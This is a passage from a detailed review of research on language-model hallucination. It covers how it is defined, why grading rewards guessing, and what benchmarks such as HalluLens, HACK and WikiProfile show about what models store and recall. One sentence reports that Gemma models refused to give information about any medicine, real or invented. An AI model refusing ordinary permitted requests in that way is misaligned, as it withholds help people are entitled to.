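When the model answers prompts, V and E refer to the responses to one question. A question about a birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". If the model gets 10% of the quiz wrong and δ is 1%, it must give wrong answers at least 18.5% of the time (20% − 0.5% − 1%).

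The earlier result about facts seen once follows as a special case. If 20% of the training examples about birthdays are about a person whose birthday appears nowhere else in the data, a calibrated model should get about 20% of birthdays wrong. The small corrections in the theorem lower this to about 18% with 100 million examples and perfect calibration.

Kalai and colleagues note that the result also holds if "hallucination" means output not grounded in the training data. It holds because they assume the training data are true, so no false answer can be grounded in them. Without this assumption, the two definitions again classify some answers differently. For example, the answer "Bradford", which the model learned from a mistaken biographical note, is false but grounded in the training data.

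### What abstention changes

In reply to claims that hallucination is inevitable, Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates. It has a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to anything it can't answer with them. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have had pre-training but no post-training. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, also says that hallucinations are not inevitable, since models can abstain. It adds that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer.

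Abstention doesn't have the same effect on every result:

| Result | What counts as a hallucination | Does abstaining avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | any difference from the one correct answer | not by the written definition, because "I don't know" is also different |
| Suzuki and colleagues | any output outside a set of acceptable answers | only if the set includes abstention |
| Kalai and Vempala | a false statement | yes, but the model must give up calibration |
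| Kalai and colleagues | a plausible falsehood | yes, if the model abstains more often than its training data do |

Xu and colleagues' definition would count "I don't know" as a hallucination, but they later write, somewhat inconsistently, that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They add that a model can decline any number of questions, but once it answers one outside its training data, some answer key will make that answer wrong. Their theorem therefore still applies to any model that sometimes answers new questions, but not to the system with the database, which never does.

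Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training data does not remove the statistical pressure to make errors. A calibrated model will give that answer about as often as it appears in the data, and will guess in some of the remaining cases. To avoid all errors, the model has to depart from the pattern it learned. Post-training can make it do so, but it will then give somewhat fewer useful answers.

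### Why models still guess

Models still hallucinate even though post-training can teach them to abstain, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is only 10% sure gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining, so guessing is always the better strategy. Searching the web doesn't change this, because guessing still scores higher on average whenever the search fails.

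"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, which uses a ten-point scale. Even there, a reply that doesn't help the user may get 3 or 4 points, while a fair answer with factual errors may get 5 or 6.

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a confidence threshold, t, and a penalty for wrong answers of t/(1 − t) points. A right answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0. If the model has a probability p of being right, its average score for answering is:

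p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is better than abstaining when this is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − t gives:

p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0

p − pt − t + pt > 0

p > t

So answering improves the model's expected score only when its confidence is above the threshold. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2.) A model that is 80% sure should answer, because it will score 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average. At 70% it should abstain, because answering would score 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 on average. At exactly 75%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score.

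### The same models under different rules

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, showed how much the scoring rule matters. They gave two OpenAI models the 4,326 factual questions of a test called SimpleQA, without telling them how they would be scored. The last two columns here apply the penalty rule to their results:

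| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 | −46.4 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 | −209.8 |

o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but it gave more than three times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. When both models were told to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%. GPT-5-mini therefore scored lower in the first test because it abstained, not because it was less able to answer correctly.

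They also tried a simple way of reducing hallucinations on four leading models, in which each model answered twice and abstained if the answers were inconsistent. With ordinary questions, this lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 71% to 61%, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have rejected it. With a stated penalty of 1, it raised the model's score from 0.46 to 0.55. Without this method, all four models scored below zero when the stated penalty was 3 or 9, so they would have scored higher by always abstaining.

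These experiments show that ordinary grading favours guessing, but not that it is the main reason models guess. Testing this would require training similar models under different scoring rules and comparing them. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal also has a practical weakness, because real users rarely say how confident they want a model to be.

### The Omniscience Index

Some newer tests do penalise wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), by Declan Jackson, William Keating and colleagues, tests models with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its score, the Omniscience Index, is in effect the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with abstentions counted as zero. This is the penalty rule with t = 0.5, so a model raises its expected score by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure. When the test came out in November, the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus,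 scored 4.8, and only three models scored above zero.

Scores have risen a great deal since then. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version from the testing company Artificial Analysis, dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Even so, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%, which implies that it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly and leaves about 9% without a full answer.

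Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which uses a different denominator:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ all responses that are not right

By this measure, Claude Fable 5.2 has a rate of roughly 12/21, or 57%, although it has the best overall score. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4%. The small model LFM3-1.7B has a rate of only 8%, because a model can lower its rate by declining questions it can't answer, however many there are. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of 0% and an Omniscience Index of 0.

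## Training data as the standard: separating hallucination from factuality, 2024 to 2025

In April 2025, *HalluLens*, by Bang and colleagues at Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, defined hallucination as output inconsistent with the training data or the input. It treated factuality as a separate problem that needs its own tests. Under this definition, a wrong answer that a model made up is a hallucination, but one it learned from a mistaken web page is not. The Omniscience Index deducts the same amount for both.

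### Two papers cited for the distinction

Bang and colleagues cite two earlier works in support of keeping hallucination and factuality apart, but only one of them clearly does so.

Augenstein, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) counted factual error as a type of hallucination in *Factuality Challenges in the Era of Large Language Models*, which discussed what chatbots would mean for fact-checkers. They described hallucinations as factually false statements, and later divided them into text that is unfaithful to the input and text that is wrong about the world. The journal version, *Factuality challenges in the era of large language models and opportunities for fact-checking* (2024), still equated hallucinations with "false, erroneous or misleading content". Its table of challenges, which Augenstein (2024) reproduced in the slides *Detecting Factual Errors of Large Language Models*, lists hallucinations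 among the problems of outdated knowledge, although Bang and colleagues say that an outdated answer is not a hallucination.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Survey on Factuality in Large Language Models*, did make the distinction. They use "factuality" for a model's ability to learn and use facts, and "hallucination" for baseless or unwarranted content. Their examples show how the two can differ:

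- A user asks for a story about a rabbit and a wolf who become friends, and the model writes about a rabbit and a dog. This is a hallucination but not a factual error.
- A user asks for the capital of France, and the model answers "Paris, which is known for the Eiffel Tower." Wang and colleagues call this a hallucination because the user didn't ask about the tower, although the statement is true.
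- A user asks who landed on the moon with Apollo 11, and the model names only Neil Armstrong. The answer is incomplete, which is a problem of factuality, but it isn't a hallucination.

The Paris example uses the word more broadly than most researchers would, since many helpful answers add something the user didn't ask for. Wang and colleagues also compare hallucinated output with the prompt or with "certain sources", and do not use the training data as the standard. At least one 2023 definition had mentioned the training data, but Bang and colleagues built a full set of categories and a test around it.

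### The Olympics example

In *HalluLens*, Bang and colleagues trace the confusion to the word "source" in the 2022 definition by Ji and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the later paper. When chatbots began to answer without a source text, the surveys by Zhang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues treated facts about the world as the source. Bang and colleagues use the training data instead. They argue that judging factuality requires an authority outside the model, while judging hallucination requires only the texts that the model had access to.

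They illustrate this with questions about the latest Summer Olympics, which at the time were the Paris Games of 2024:

| Supplied document | Model's answer | True? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | Tokyo, in 2021 | no | not a hallucination, because the training data end in September 2023 |
| none | Cape Town | no | extrinsic hallucination, because Cape Town has never hosted the Games |
| says the 2024 Games took place on Mars | Paris | yes | intrinsic hallucination, because the user asked what the document says |

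By the same reasoning, "Mars" would be false but not a hallucination in the last case. That seems right for a user who wants to know what the document says.

The Tokyo case is less clear than it looks, because many web pages from before September 2023 must have said that Paris would host the Games in 2024. The training data therefore support the claim that Tokyo was the most recent host as of 2023, but not necessarily the claim that it still is. A more careful answer could have included the date up to which the information was current. Evans and colleagues might have called the answer a negligent falsehood if the model could feasibly have detected that it was out of date.

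The practical argument for separating hallucination from factual error is that they have different remedies. Training a model to abstain when it is unsure reduces hallucination but adds no knowledge. A web search can supply new facts without making the model better at recognising what it doesn't know. In the earlier example of 100 wrong answers, a web search fixed the 40 that were out of date. If those 40 matched the training data, they don't count as hallucinations under this distinction, so the developer can't claim to have reduced hallucinations by 40%.

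### What "extrinsic" now means

Ji and colleagues compared both intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations with the supplied text. Bang and colleagues kept the two terms but redefined them. Their intrinsic hallucinations include anything that contradicts the input or lacks support in it, while their extrinsic hallucinations are inconsistent with the training data and neither supported nor refuted by the input.

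Other researchers have since used both the old and new meanings. *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025), published three months before *HalluLens*, kept the meaning from 2020. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) adopted the new one and found that measures of a model's uncertainty were often only weakly related to hallucination.

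The change affects even simple cases. Suppose a model summarises an article about a poet from Leeds and adds the words "Leeds-born". The addition is true and appears in the training data, but the article doesn't mention a birthplace.

| Work | Meaning of "extrinsic" | Label for "Leeds-born" |
|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues, 2020 | adds information that a reader can't infer from the document | extrinsic |
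| Ji and colleagues, 2022 | the source neither supports nor contradicts it | extrinsic |
| Ravichander and colleagues, January 2025 | adds information that a reader can't infer from the input | extrinsic |
| Bang and colleagues, April 2025 | inconsistent with the training data | intrinsic |
| Agnimo and colleagues, 2026 | unsupported by what the model should have met in pre-training | intrinsic |

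If the model had written "Hull-born" and nothing in the training data supported it, the addition would fit both of Bang and colleagues' categories. It would be intrinsic because the article doesn't support it, and extrinsic because it is inconsistent with the training data. Rates of extrinsic hallucination therefore can't be compared between papers that use the old meaning and papers that use the new one.

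### Three tests of extrinsic hallucination

Bang and colleagues did not have the training data of the models they tested, so they used Wikipedia as a substitute, assuming that most advanced models had learned from it.

Their first test, PreciseWikiQA, asks 5,000 short questions, such as who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951. Software writes new questions for each evaluation, so that developers can't train on them by accident:

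1. It sorts 44,754 good-quality Wikipedia pages into ten groups by how central they are in the network of links between pages. Central pages are probably about subjects that also appear often elsewhere in the training data.
2. It picks 500 pages from each group and one section from each page.
3. A Llama model writes a question about the section, then answers it from the same section in a separate step. The software discards questions that the section can't answer or whose answers are longer than ten words.
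4. The tested model answers from memory, and the Llama model judges whether it declined, answered correctly or answered incorrectly.

People who checked 250 of the automatically written answers found 97.2% of them correct. The test gives three figures, which are related as follows:

share right = (1 − share declined) × (1 − share wrong among answered questions)

Bang and colleagues define the hallucination rate as the share of answered questions that the model gets wrong. They call every refusal a "false refusal" because they assume the answer was in the training data.

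LongWiki has 250 questions that need answers of at least a paragraph, such as a description of a cyclone's effects on the island of Réunion. A program splits each reply into claims and looks for support in Wikipedia. Bang and colleagues avoided a general web search because it could find facts newer than the training data. To stop models from scoring well with very short replies, they combine the share of claims that are supported with the number of supported claims divided by a target of 32. For example, a reply with 24 supported claims out of 40 scores 60% on the first measure and 75% on the second.

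The NonExistentRefusal test consists of questions about things that don't exist, and a model fails if it describes them as though they were real. For one part, the researchers mixed the names of real species and medicines to create 8,000 new ones, such as an animal called "Penapis lusitanica". For the other, they used language models to invent businesses, events and products, then confirmed with a web search that the names were unused.

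The results for seven of the 13 models show how much the tests differ:

| Model | Short questions: declined | Short questions: wrong when answered | Short questions: right | Long replies: claims with support | Invented things accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 45.2% | 52.6% | 71.0% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.8% | 26.8% | 31.6% | 56.9% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.0% | 50.2% | 39.8% | 52.4% | 40.8% |
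| Claude 3 Sonnet | 56.7% | 56.2% | 19.0% | 57.0% | 36.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 48.4% | 8.7% | 45.4% | 13.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.9% | 85.2% | 12.7% | 44.5% | 49.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.8% | 81.2% | 17.3% | 39.5% | 86.4% |

All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. GPT-4o got the most short questions right and gave the best-supported long replies, but it accepted invented things six times as often as Llama 3.1 405B. Of all the short questions, including those the models declined, GPT-4o answered about 43% incorrectly and Llama 3.1 405B about 12%.

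Hallucination rates also depend on the denominator. Bang and colleagues divide wrong answers by attempted answers, which gives rates of 45% for GPT-4o and 27% for Llama 3.1 405B. Artificial Analysis divides wrong answers by all responses that are not correct, which would give about 91% and 17%.

A model can also score low for an unrelated reason. Google's Gemma models accepted none of the invented medicines, but only because they refused to give information about any medicine, real or invented.

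A more serious limitation is that these tests rarely separate the two definitions. A wrong answer to a question from Wikipedia is normally both false and inconsistent with Wikipedia, and a description of an imaginary animal is both false and unsupported by the training data. Someone who defined hallucination as factual error could use the same tests and get almost the same results. Bang and colleagues found that models ranked in a similar order on SimpleQA, a factuality test that takes about 80% of its questions from Wikipedia. Their tests exclude most questions where the training data are likely to be outdated or wrong, which is where the new definition would make a difference.

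For intrinsic hallucination, *HalluLens* relies on existing tests, one of which, FaithEval, separates faithfulness from truth. It includes documents that contradict common knowledge, like the one about Olympics on Mars. Models often answered with the commonly known fact instead of what the document said. They did much better on ordinary news summaries. By December 2024, GPT-4o had a hallucination rate of 1.5% on a widely used summarisation test.

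### The case against TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin and colleagues published in 2021, contains questions that people may answer by repeating popular misconceptions. Researchers often use it to measure hallucination. Bang and colleagues object that a model that repeats a misconception has usually learned it from its training data. Its answer is false but consistent with those data, so the test measures factuality. They add that some of the correct answers change over time, so the test also measures knowledge of current facts.

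Bang and colleagues also found problems with the test's answers and scoring. In the usual version, a program selects whichever of several prepared answers the model gives the highest probability, so an answer may be selected because of its tone. They had Llama 3.1 405B write full answers and compared these with the official ones. On more than 200 questions, about a quarter of the test, the scoring had marked the model wrong when it may have been right.

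One question is what visionaries in California took to get all their ideas, and the official answer is that they got their ideas from different sources. A Llama model replied that the user was probably thinking of a stereotype about LSD, which doesn't match the official answer but isn't false. Another question is which Asian countries "weed" is legal in. The official answer is that recreational use is illegal in all of them, although the question doesn't mention recreational use and Thailand later decriminalised cannabis for a time.

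These faults are a reason to distrust TruthfulQA as a test of factuality, but they don't affect whether it tests hallucination, which depends on whether the models' wrong answers come from the training data. Wrong answers that repeat famous myths probably do, but Bang and colleagues did not search any training data to confirm this.

### Tracing errors to the training data

Ravichander and colleagues searched training data to find where each hallucination could have come from. They define hallucination broadly, as a statement that doesn't agree with established knowledge or the supplied context. They collected about 150,000 replies from 14 models to prompts for nine tasks, such as writing programs, summarising news and finding scientific references. Software split the replies into small units and checked each against a trusted source for that task. For programs, it checked every package the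 code imported against the Python Package Index, a public catalogue. On tasks where models should answer rather than refuse, GPT-4's hallucination rate ranged from 3% for news summaries to 86% for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a number is prime.

They then sorted a selection of the errors into three types:

- Type A: the correct fact was in the training data.
- Type B: an incorrect fact was in the training data, or the model took a fact out of context.
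- Type C: neither the correct fact nor the incorrect one was there.

An error can be both type A and type B, because a large collection of web pages may contain both the truth and a falsehood. The paper's example is Barack Obama's birthplace, which news articles correctly give as Hawaii and conspiracy websites give as Kenya.

Suppose a model says that the poet from Leeds was born in Bradford. The types then relate to Bang and colleagues' definition as follows:

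| Birthplace in the training data | Type of error | Hallucination under Bang and colleagues' definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Leeds only | A | yes |
| Bradford only | B | no |
| Leeds in one document, Bradford in another | A and B | no |
| none | C | yes |

The new definition therefore excludes errors with a source in the training data, and Ravichander and colleagues' results give some idea of how many that might be. For each model, they listed the packages that it had imported but that were not in the catalogue, and searched a large body of text for the names:

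| Model | Text searched | Nonexistent packages found there |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | Dolma, the model's own training data | 28 of 73 (38%) |
| Llama 2 70B | C4, a public collection of web pages | 31 of 61 (51%) |
| Llama 3 70B | C4 | 21 of 29 (72%) |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenWebText, another public collection | 16 of 38 (42%) |
| GPT-4 | OpenWebText | 13 of 25 (52%) |

OLMo was the only one of these models with published training data, so the searches for the others used collections that may differ from what those models were trained on. The true shares for those models could be higher or lower.

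The presence of a name in a document also doesn't mean that the document made a false claim. When the researchers read some of the matching documents, they found names that belonged to a private file in someone's project, to part of another package, or to a program in a different language. Some packages were real but appeared in the catalogue under another name. For example, "rest_framework" was counted as nonexistent, but programmers import that name after installing a package called "djangorestframework". So some of these errors were probably not errors, and others were true facts taken out of context. Whether the training data "support" a name that appears only in someone's private project is a matter of interpretation, and the number of hallucinations under Bang and colleagues' definition depends on the answer.

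Other tasks produced different patterns, so one cause can't explain all hallucinations. The researchers asked models about meetings between historical figures whose lives didn't overlap, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. For 100 invented meetings from each of three models, they found that the two names rarely appeared in the same document, so the models probably hadn't copied the stories. When models named the wrong university for a US senator, the right one was often in C4, so these were type A errors for the Llama models.

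Among 100 hallucinated statements from the better systems, 83 misrepresented the article and 17 added something to it. Additions had been far more common in the 2020 study by Maynez and colleagues, perhaps partly because of the summaries its systems were trained on. OLMo produced 11 of the 17 additions. The team searched the training data for evidence of these 11 and found none, but they looked at only ten documents for each.

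### Can outsiders use this standard?

Bang and colleagues' strongest argument for using training data as the standard is that it is "internal" to the model, so nobody has to settle disputes about the world. This is an advantage for a developer who can search the data, but outsiders usually can't. Ravichander and colleagues acknowledge that undisclosed data limit the accuracy of their tracing, and call for more models with public training data.

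Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia to represent facts that a model should have seen, and made-up things to represent what it can't have seen. They suggest that developers choose a version of Wikipedia that matches their own training data. Wikipedia is a reasonable substitute for training data on famous subjects but an imperfect one elsewhere. People who checked 500 claims from the LongWiki replies could neither confirm nor refute about 5% of them from Wikipedia. The test counts such claims as hallucinations, even though a model may have learned them from a book or a news site. The automatic judgements agreed with the human ones only 76.8% of the time, so small differences between models on this test may mean little.

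### One false page

A second objection would remain even if every developer published its data. Bang and colleagues say that content is not a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it. The claim that Obama was born in Kenya would therefore not be a hallucination if it appeared on a single conspiracy website in the data, however many newspapers contradicted it. A developer could even lower a model's hallucination rate by adding false pages to its training data, as long as the model's answers stayed the same.

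Bang and colleagues would reply that the claim is still a factual error, and that a separate factuality test should count it. They call learned falsehoods undesirable. This position is consistent, but a low hallucination rate then offers little reassurance to a user who doesn't know the factuality score. A stricter rule might require support from most of the relevant documents, but documents repeating a popular myth could still outnumber those correcting it. Requiring support from reliable documents would avoid this, but someone would have to decide which documents are reliable, and that would bring back the outside authority they wanted to do without.

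Training data can also support an answer without stating it. One document might say that the poet was born in Headingley, and another that Headingley is a district of Leeds. Together they support the answer "Leeds", but a search for the poet's name next to "Leeds" would find nothing. Ravichander and colleagues recognise that facts may be present only implicitly. They also note that finding an error in the training data doesn't prove that it caused the model's mistake. To show that it did, researchers would need to compare models trained with and without the document containing the error.

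### Facts that a model saw but did not learn

A model may learn much less than it could have from its training data, as the nanochat experiment showed. Bang and colleagues accept that models learn imperfectly from their training data, and count this among the causes of extrinsic hallucination. If the data contained the correct note about the poet and the model answers "Hull", they call the answer a hallucination whether the model never learned the fact or learned it and failed to produce it.

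HalluLens also treats "I don't know" as a failure in PreciseWikiQA, because an ideal model would have learned the answer. But declining is the honest response for a model that did not learn it, and HalluLens itself recommends declining questions beyond a model's knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B declined 83% of the short questions. The test records all of these as false refusals, but it can't show how many the model could have answered.

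## Stored facts and reachable facts: tests on wrong answers, 2025 to 2026

Training data show what a model had a chance to learn, but not what it learned or can still produce. In *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), the quality of models' recall of scholarly references followed an S-shaped curve that depended on the model's number of weights and how often the topic appeared in the training data. The curve accounted for about 60% of the variation in results from 16 models. At the bottom of the curve, models filled a template with invented details. Larger models improved mostly on less-cited topics. The same documents may therefore teach a fact to a large model but not to a small one.

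A model can also lose access to facts after learning them. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on a specialist subject reduced its accuracy on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA from 65% to 44%, while its scores on two multiple-choice tests stayed stable or rose slightly. This suggests that the model could still recognise facts it no longer produced, but the multiple-choice tests cover different facts, so the scores alone can't confirm it.

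Bang and colleagues' definition doesn't distinguish between these cases, so other researchers tried to find out what information the model had stored when it answered wrongly.

### Errors despite knowledge

*Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) divided wrong answers into those a model gives because it lacks the right answer (HK−) and those it gives despite having the right answer (HK+). *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) kept this division and added a second, based on how certain the model was.

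*HACK* still defines hallucinations as factually incorrect outputs. In practice, it counts any answer that differs from the official one as a hallucination. It therefore keeps the word's broad meaning and sorts factual errors by what the model knew.

The procedure for deciding whether a model knows an answer is simple:

1. Show the model three worked examples and ask a question. Record its most probable answer and five random draws at a temperature of 0.5.
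2. If all six answers are right, the model has the knowledge. If none is right, it lacks the knowledge, and its answer is an HK− error. Set aside anything in between.
3. For the questions it knows, change the text that comes before the question and ask again. A wrong answer is now an HK+ error.

Llama 3.1 8B got all six answers right for 66% of the TriviaQA questions and none right for 31%, which left only about 3% in between. On Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google, it got all six right for 31% and none right for 64%, which left about 5%.

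The changes in the third step were mostly harmless. Some prompts told the model to be accurate, some imitated a hesitant user, and one told a misspelled story about two students who only needed to pass a test. With these prompts, the three main models gave wrong answers to about 4% to 6% of the known questions from TriviaQA and 7% to 14% of those from Natural Questions. In the 2024 study, Simhi and colleagues also put false answers into the prompt, which raised the highest rate to 24%.

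Llama correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" when the prompt asked for truthful and meticulously accurate responses. The request for accuracy may not have caused the error, because that prompt also contained one worked example instead of three.

Models tended to make HK+ errors on different questions, so one model's errors are a poor guide to another's. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical sets), the overlap between any two models' knowledge was about 0.64 on Natural Questions and 0.82 on TriviaQA, but the overlap between their HK+ errors was only 0.09 to 0.16.

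### Steering as a check

Six answers are indirect evidence of what the weights contain, so in 2024 Simhi and colleagues checked their labels by adding an instruction to give entirely factual answers regardless of any problems in the text. The instruction corrected 9% to 51% of the HK+ errors, but only about 1% to 3% of the HK− errors.

For *HACK* they used steering, which alters a model's hidden states while it is answering:

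new state = old state + α × (average state for right answers − average state for wrong answers)

The number α sets the strength of the change. Suppose a state had only two numbers, with an average of (2, 1) for right answers and (1, 3) for wrong ones. The difference is (1, −2), and α = 0.5 adds half of it, so a state of (1, 2) becomes (1.5, 1). The researchers made this change in 48 attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information between tokens.

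Steering supplies no facts about the question, so it should help mainly when the model already has the answer. It corrected up to 22% of the HK+ errors but under 8% of the HK− errors.

This difference supports the division into two groups, but it is weak evidence about any single answer. Steering left roughly four in five HK+ errors uncorrected, so a failure to correct an error doesn't prove ignorance. Where steering did correct HK− errors, either the six attempts had missed a stored answer or the altered model guessed correctly. The difference may also be partly due to how the researchers chose the HK+ errors. The model had just answered those questions correctly six times with a similar prompt, so a small change to the model may have been enough to restore the earlier answer.

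Simhi and colleagues acknowledge that a model can encode a fact it consistently fails to produce, as researchers studying hidden knowledge found with probes. Some of the errors they classify as HK− may therefore involve stored facts.

### Four classes of error

Earlier in 2025, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues) had shown that models can be highly certain of a wrong answer even when they have the right one. *HACK* sorts wrong answers into four classes, by whether the model has the right answer and whether it is certain of the wrong one. In these invented examples, the poet was born in Leeds and the model answers "Hull".

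| Class | Six earlier answers | Probability of "Hull" |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty misalignment | all Leeds | 95% |
| Hesitation | all Leeds | 40% |
| Uninformed guess | never Leeds | 95% |
| Informed hedging | never Leeds | 30% |

The last name is confusing, because the model lacks the information and may not hedge in words.

The researchers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the second most probable token's, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Depending on the model, the questions and the measure, between 9% and 43% of the HK+ errors were above the cut-off for certainty.

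These percentages are shares of the errors made despite stored knowledge, not of all errors or all answers. If a model got 100 of 1,000 questions wrong even though it had stored the answers, it would have given 9 to 43 of those 100 wrong answers with high certainty. A program that makes the model abstain only when its certainty is low would not stop those answers.

Some errors also recurred across different prompts more often than chance would explain. But the researchers provoked the errors deliberately, and most of their models had only 7 to 9 billion weights, so the rates don't show how often people encounter such errors in ordinary use.

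### Encoded facts and known facts

*HACK* tests each question separately, while *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tests each fact with ten questions. An "empty shelf" is a fact the model never stored, and a "lost key" is a fact it stored but can't reach. The paper's test, WikiProfile, covers 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A language model wrote the questions, and people reviewed the facts that strong models had the most trouble with.

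One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. Six of the ten questions determine whether a model has encoded and knows this fact:

- **Completion:** the model receives the Wikipedia text up to Paterson's name and has to continue it.
- **Question in context:** the model receives nearly the same text, followed by a question that asks for the bassist's name.
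- **Two direct questions:** the model has to name the bassist without the Wikipedia text.
- **Two reverse questions:** the model has to name the band that Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again.

The other four are multiple-choice versions of the direct and reverse questions. The model answers every question eight times at a temperature of 1, and each question gets a grade:

g = right answers ÷ (right answers + wrong answers)

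Partly right answers and refusals, which were rare, don't count toward the grade. A model that gave one right answer and declined seven times would therefore get a perfect grade.

The definitions are:

encodes: g > 0.5 on **at least one** of the two tasks with the Wikipedia text

knows: g > 0.5 on **all four** questions without that text

The researchers tested knowledge with and without thinking, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. They always tested encoding without it, so that a model would be less able to work out the missing name from other facts. The results put each fact in one of five profiles:

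| Profile | Encoded? | Known without thinking? | Known with thinking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | yes | yes | not needed |
| Recall with thinking | yes | no | yes |
| Recall failure | yes | no | no |
| Inference without encoding | no | no | yes |
| Encoding failure | no | no | no |

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models. Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall 25% to 33% of the facts (another passage in the paper gives 26% to 34%). With thinking, they still failed to recall 11% to 12%.

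Smaller models stored fewer facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% of facts in the model with 1 billion weights to 23% in the model with 27 billion. But recall failures were more common in larger models, affecting up to 33% of facts even with thinking.

### How much of the gap comes from the definitions?

These definitions set a much higher standard for knowing a fact than for encoding it. A model with an independent 93% chance of passing each task would encode 99.5% of the facts (1 − 0.07²) but know only 75% of them (0.93⁴).

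The example exaggerates the effect, because a model that passes one task about a fact is usually more likely to pass the others. But GPT-5's results suggest that the gap is partly real. It passed both direct questions for only about 83% of the facts it had encoded. Those questions ask for the same name as the encoding tasks, so difficulty with reverse questions can't explain the other 17%.

The Wikipedia text may also make the encoding tasks too easy, because it names the city and the other members of the band, which could help a model guess. Calderon and colleagues tried to select answers that a reader couldn't guess, but a correct completion is still only indirect evidence that the weights contain the fact.

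By the same reasoning, a model that encodes a fact can't necessarily access it. The text before Paterson's name contains information that an ordinary question leaves out, so completing that text correctly doesn't show that the model could ever give his name without that information.

### Rare facts and reverse questions

Recall failures were most common for obscure facts. The researchers compared facts from the most viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the least viewed fifth. These are the results for Gemini 3 Pro:

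| | Most viewed pages | Least viewed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Encoded facts known without thinking | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Further encoded facts known with thinking | 11.3% | 20.1% |

Encoding differed by only 5 points, but recall differed by 21. For the strongest models, obscurity therefore seems to hinder recall more than storage. *Predictable Confabulations* attributes failures on obscure topics to a model's limited capacity. But a model that can't produce a reference may still have stored it, so the paper's recall scores alone don't contradict the WikiProfile results.

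Reverse questions were also difficult. GPT-5 recalled about 83% of the facts it had encoded when tested with direct questions and 74% with reverse ones. In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were about as easy as direct ones or easier. Calderon and colleagues infer that models store the link in both directions but recall it less reliably in reverse.

However, multiple-choice scores may overstate what the models know. For the question about Paterson's band, the options are Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. According to the question, three founders came from Friends Again, so a model could rule that option out without knowing the answer.

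The study found no significant difference between formal and conversational wordings of the same questions. This need not conflict with *HACK*, in which small changes to a prompt produced errors, because *HACK* changed the text around the question instead of rewording the question itself. WikiProfile also compared overall success rates, so wording could still matter for individual facts if the gains and losses balanced out.

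### What thinking recovers

In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that they couldn't recall directly, but no more than about 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded.

Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps a model recall facts it has stored. They consider it less likely that the model deduces the answer from other facts, because each question concerns a single link between two things and because thinking helped much more with encoded facts. Thinking might also help by producing more varied answers, one of which happens to be right, but this can't explain why it made right answers more consistent in most of the models trained to think. In the Gemma models, which had no such training, asking for step-by-step reasoning produced more occasional right answers but made the models less consistent.

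Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, also found that thinking helped models reach answers to simple questions that were otherwise effectively unreachable. But when a model invented facts while thinking, its final answer was more likely to be wrong.

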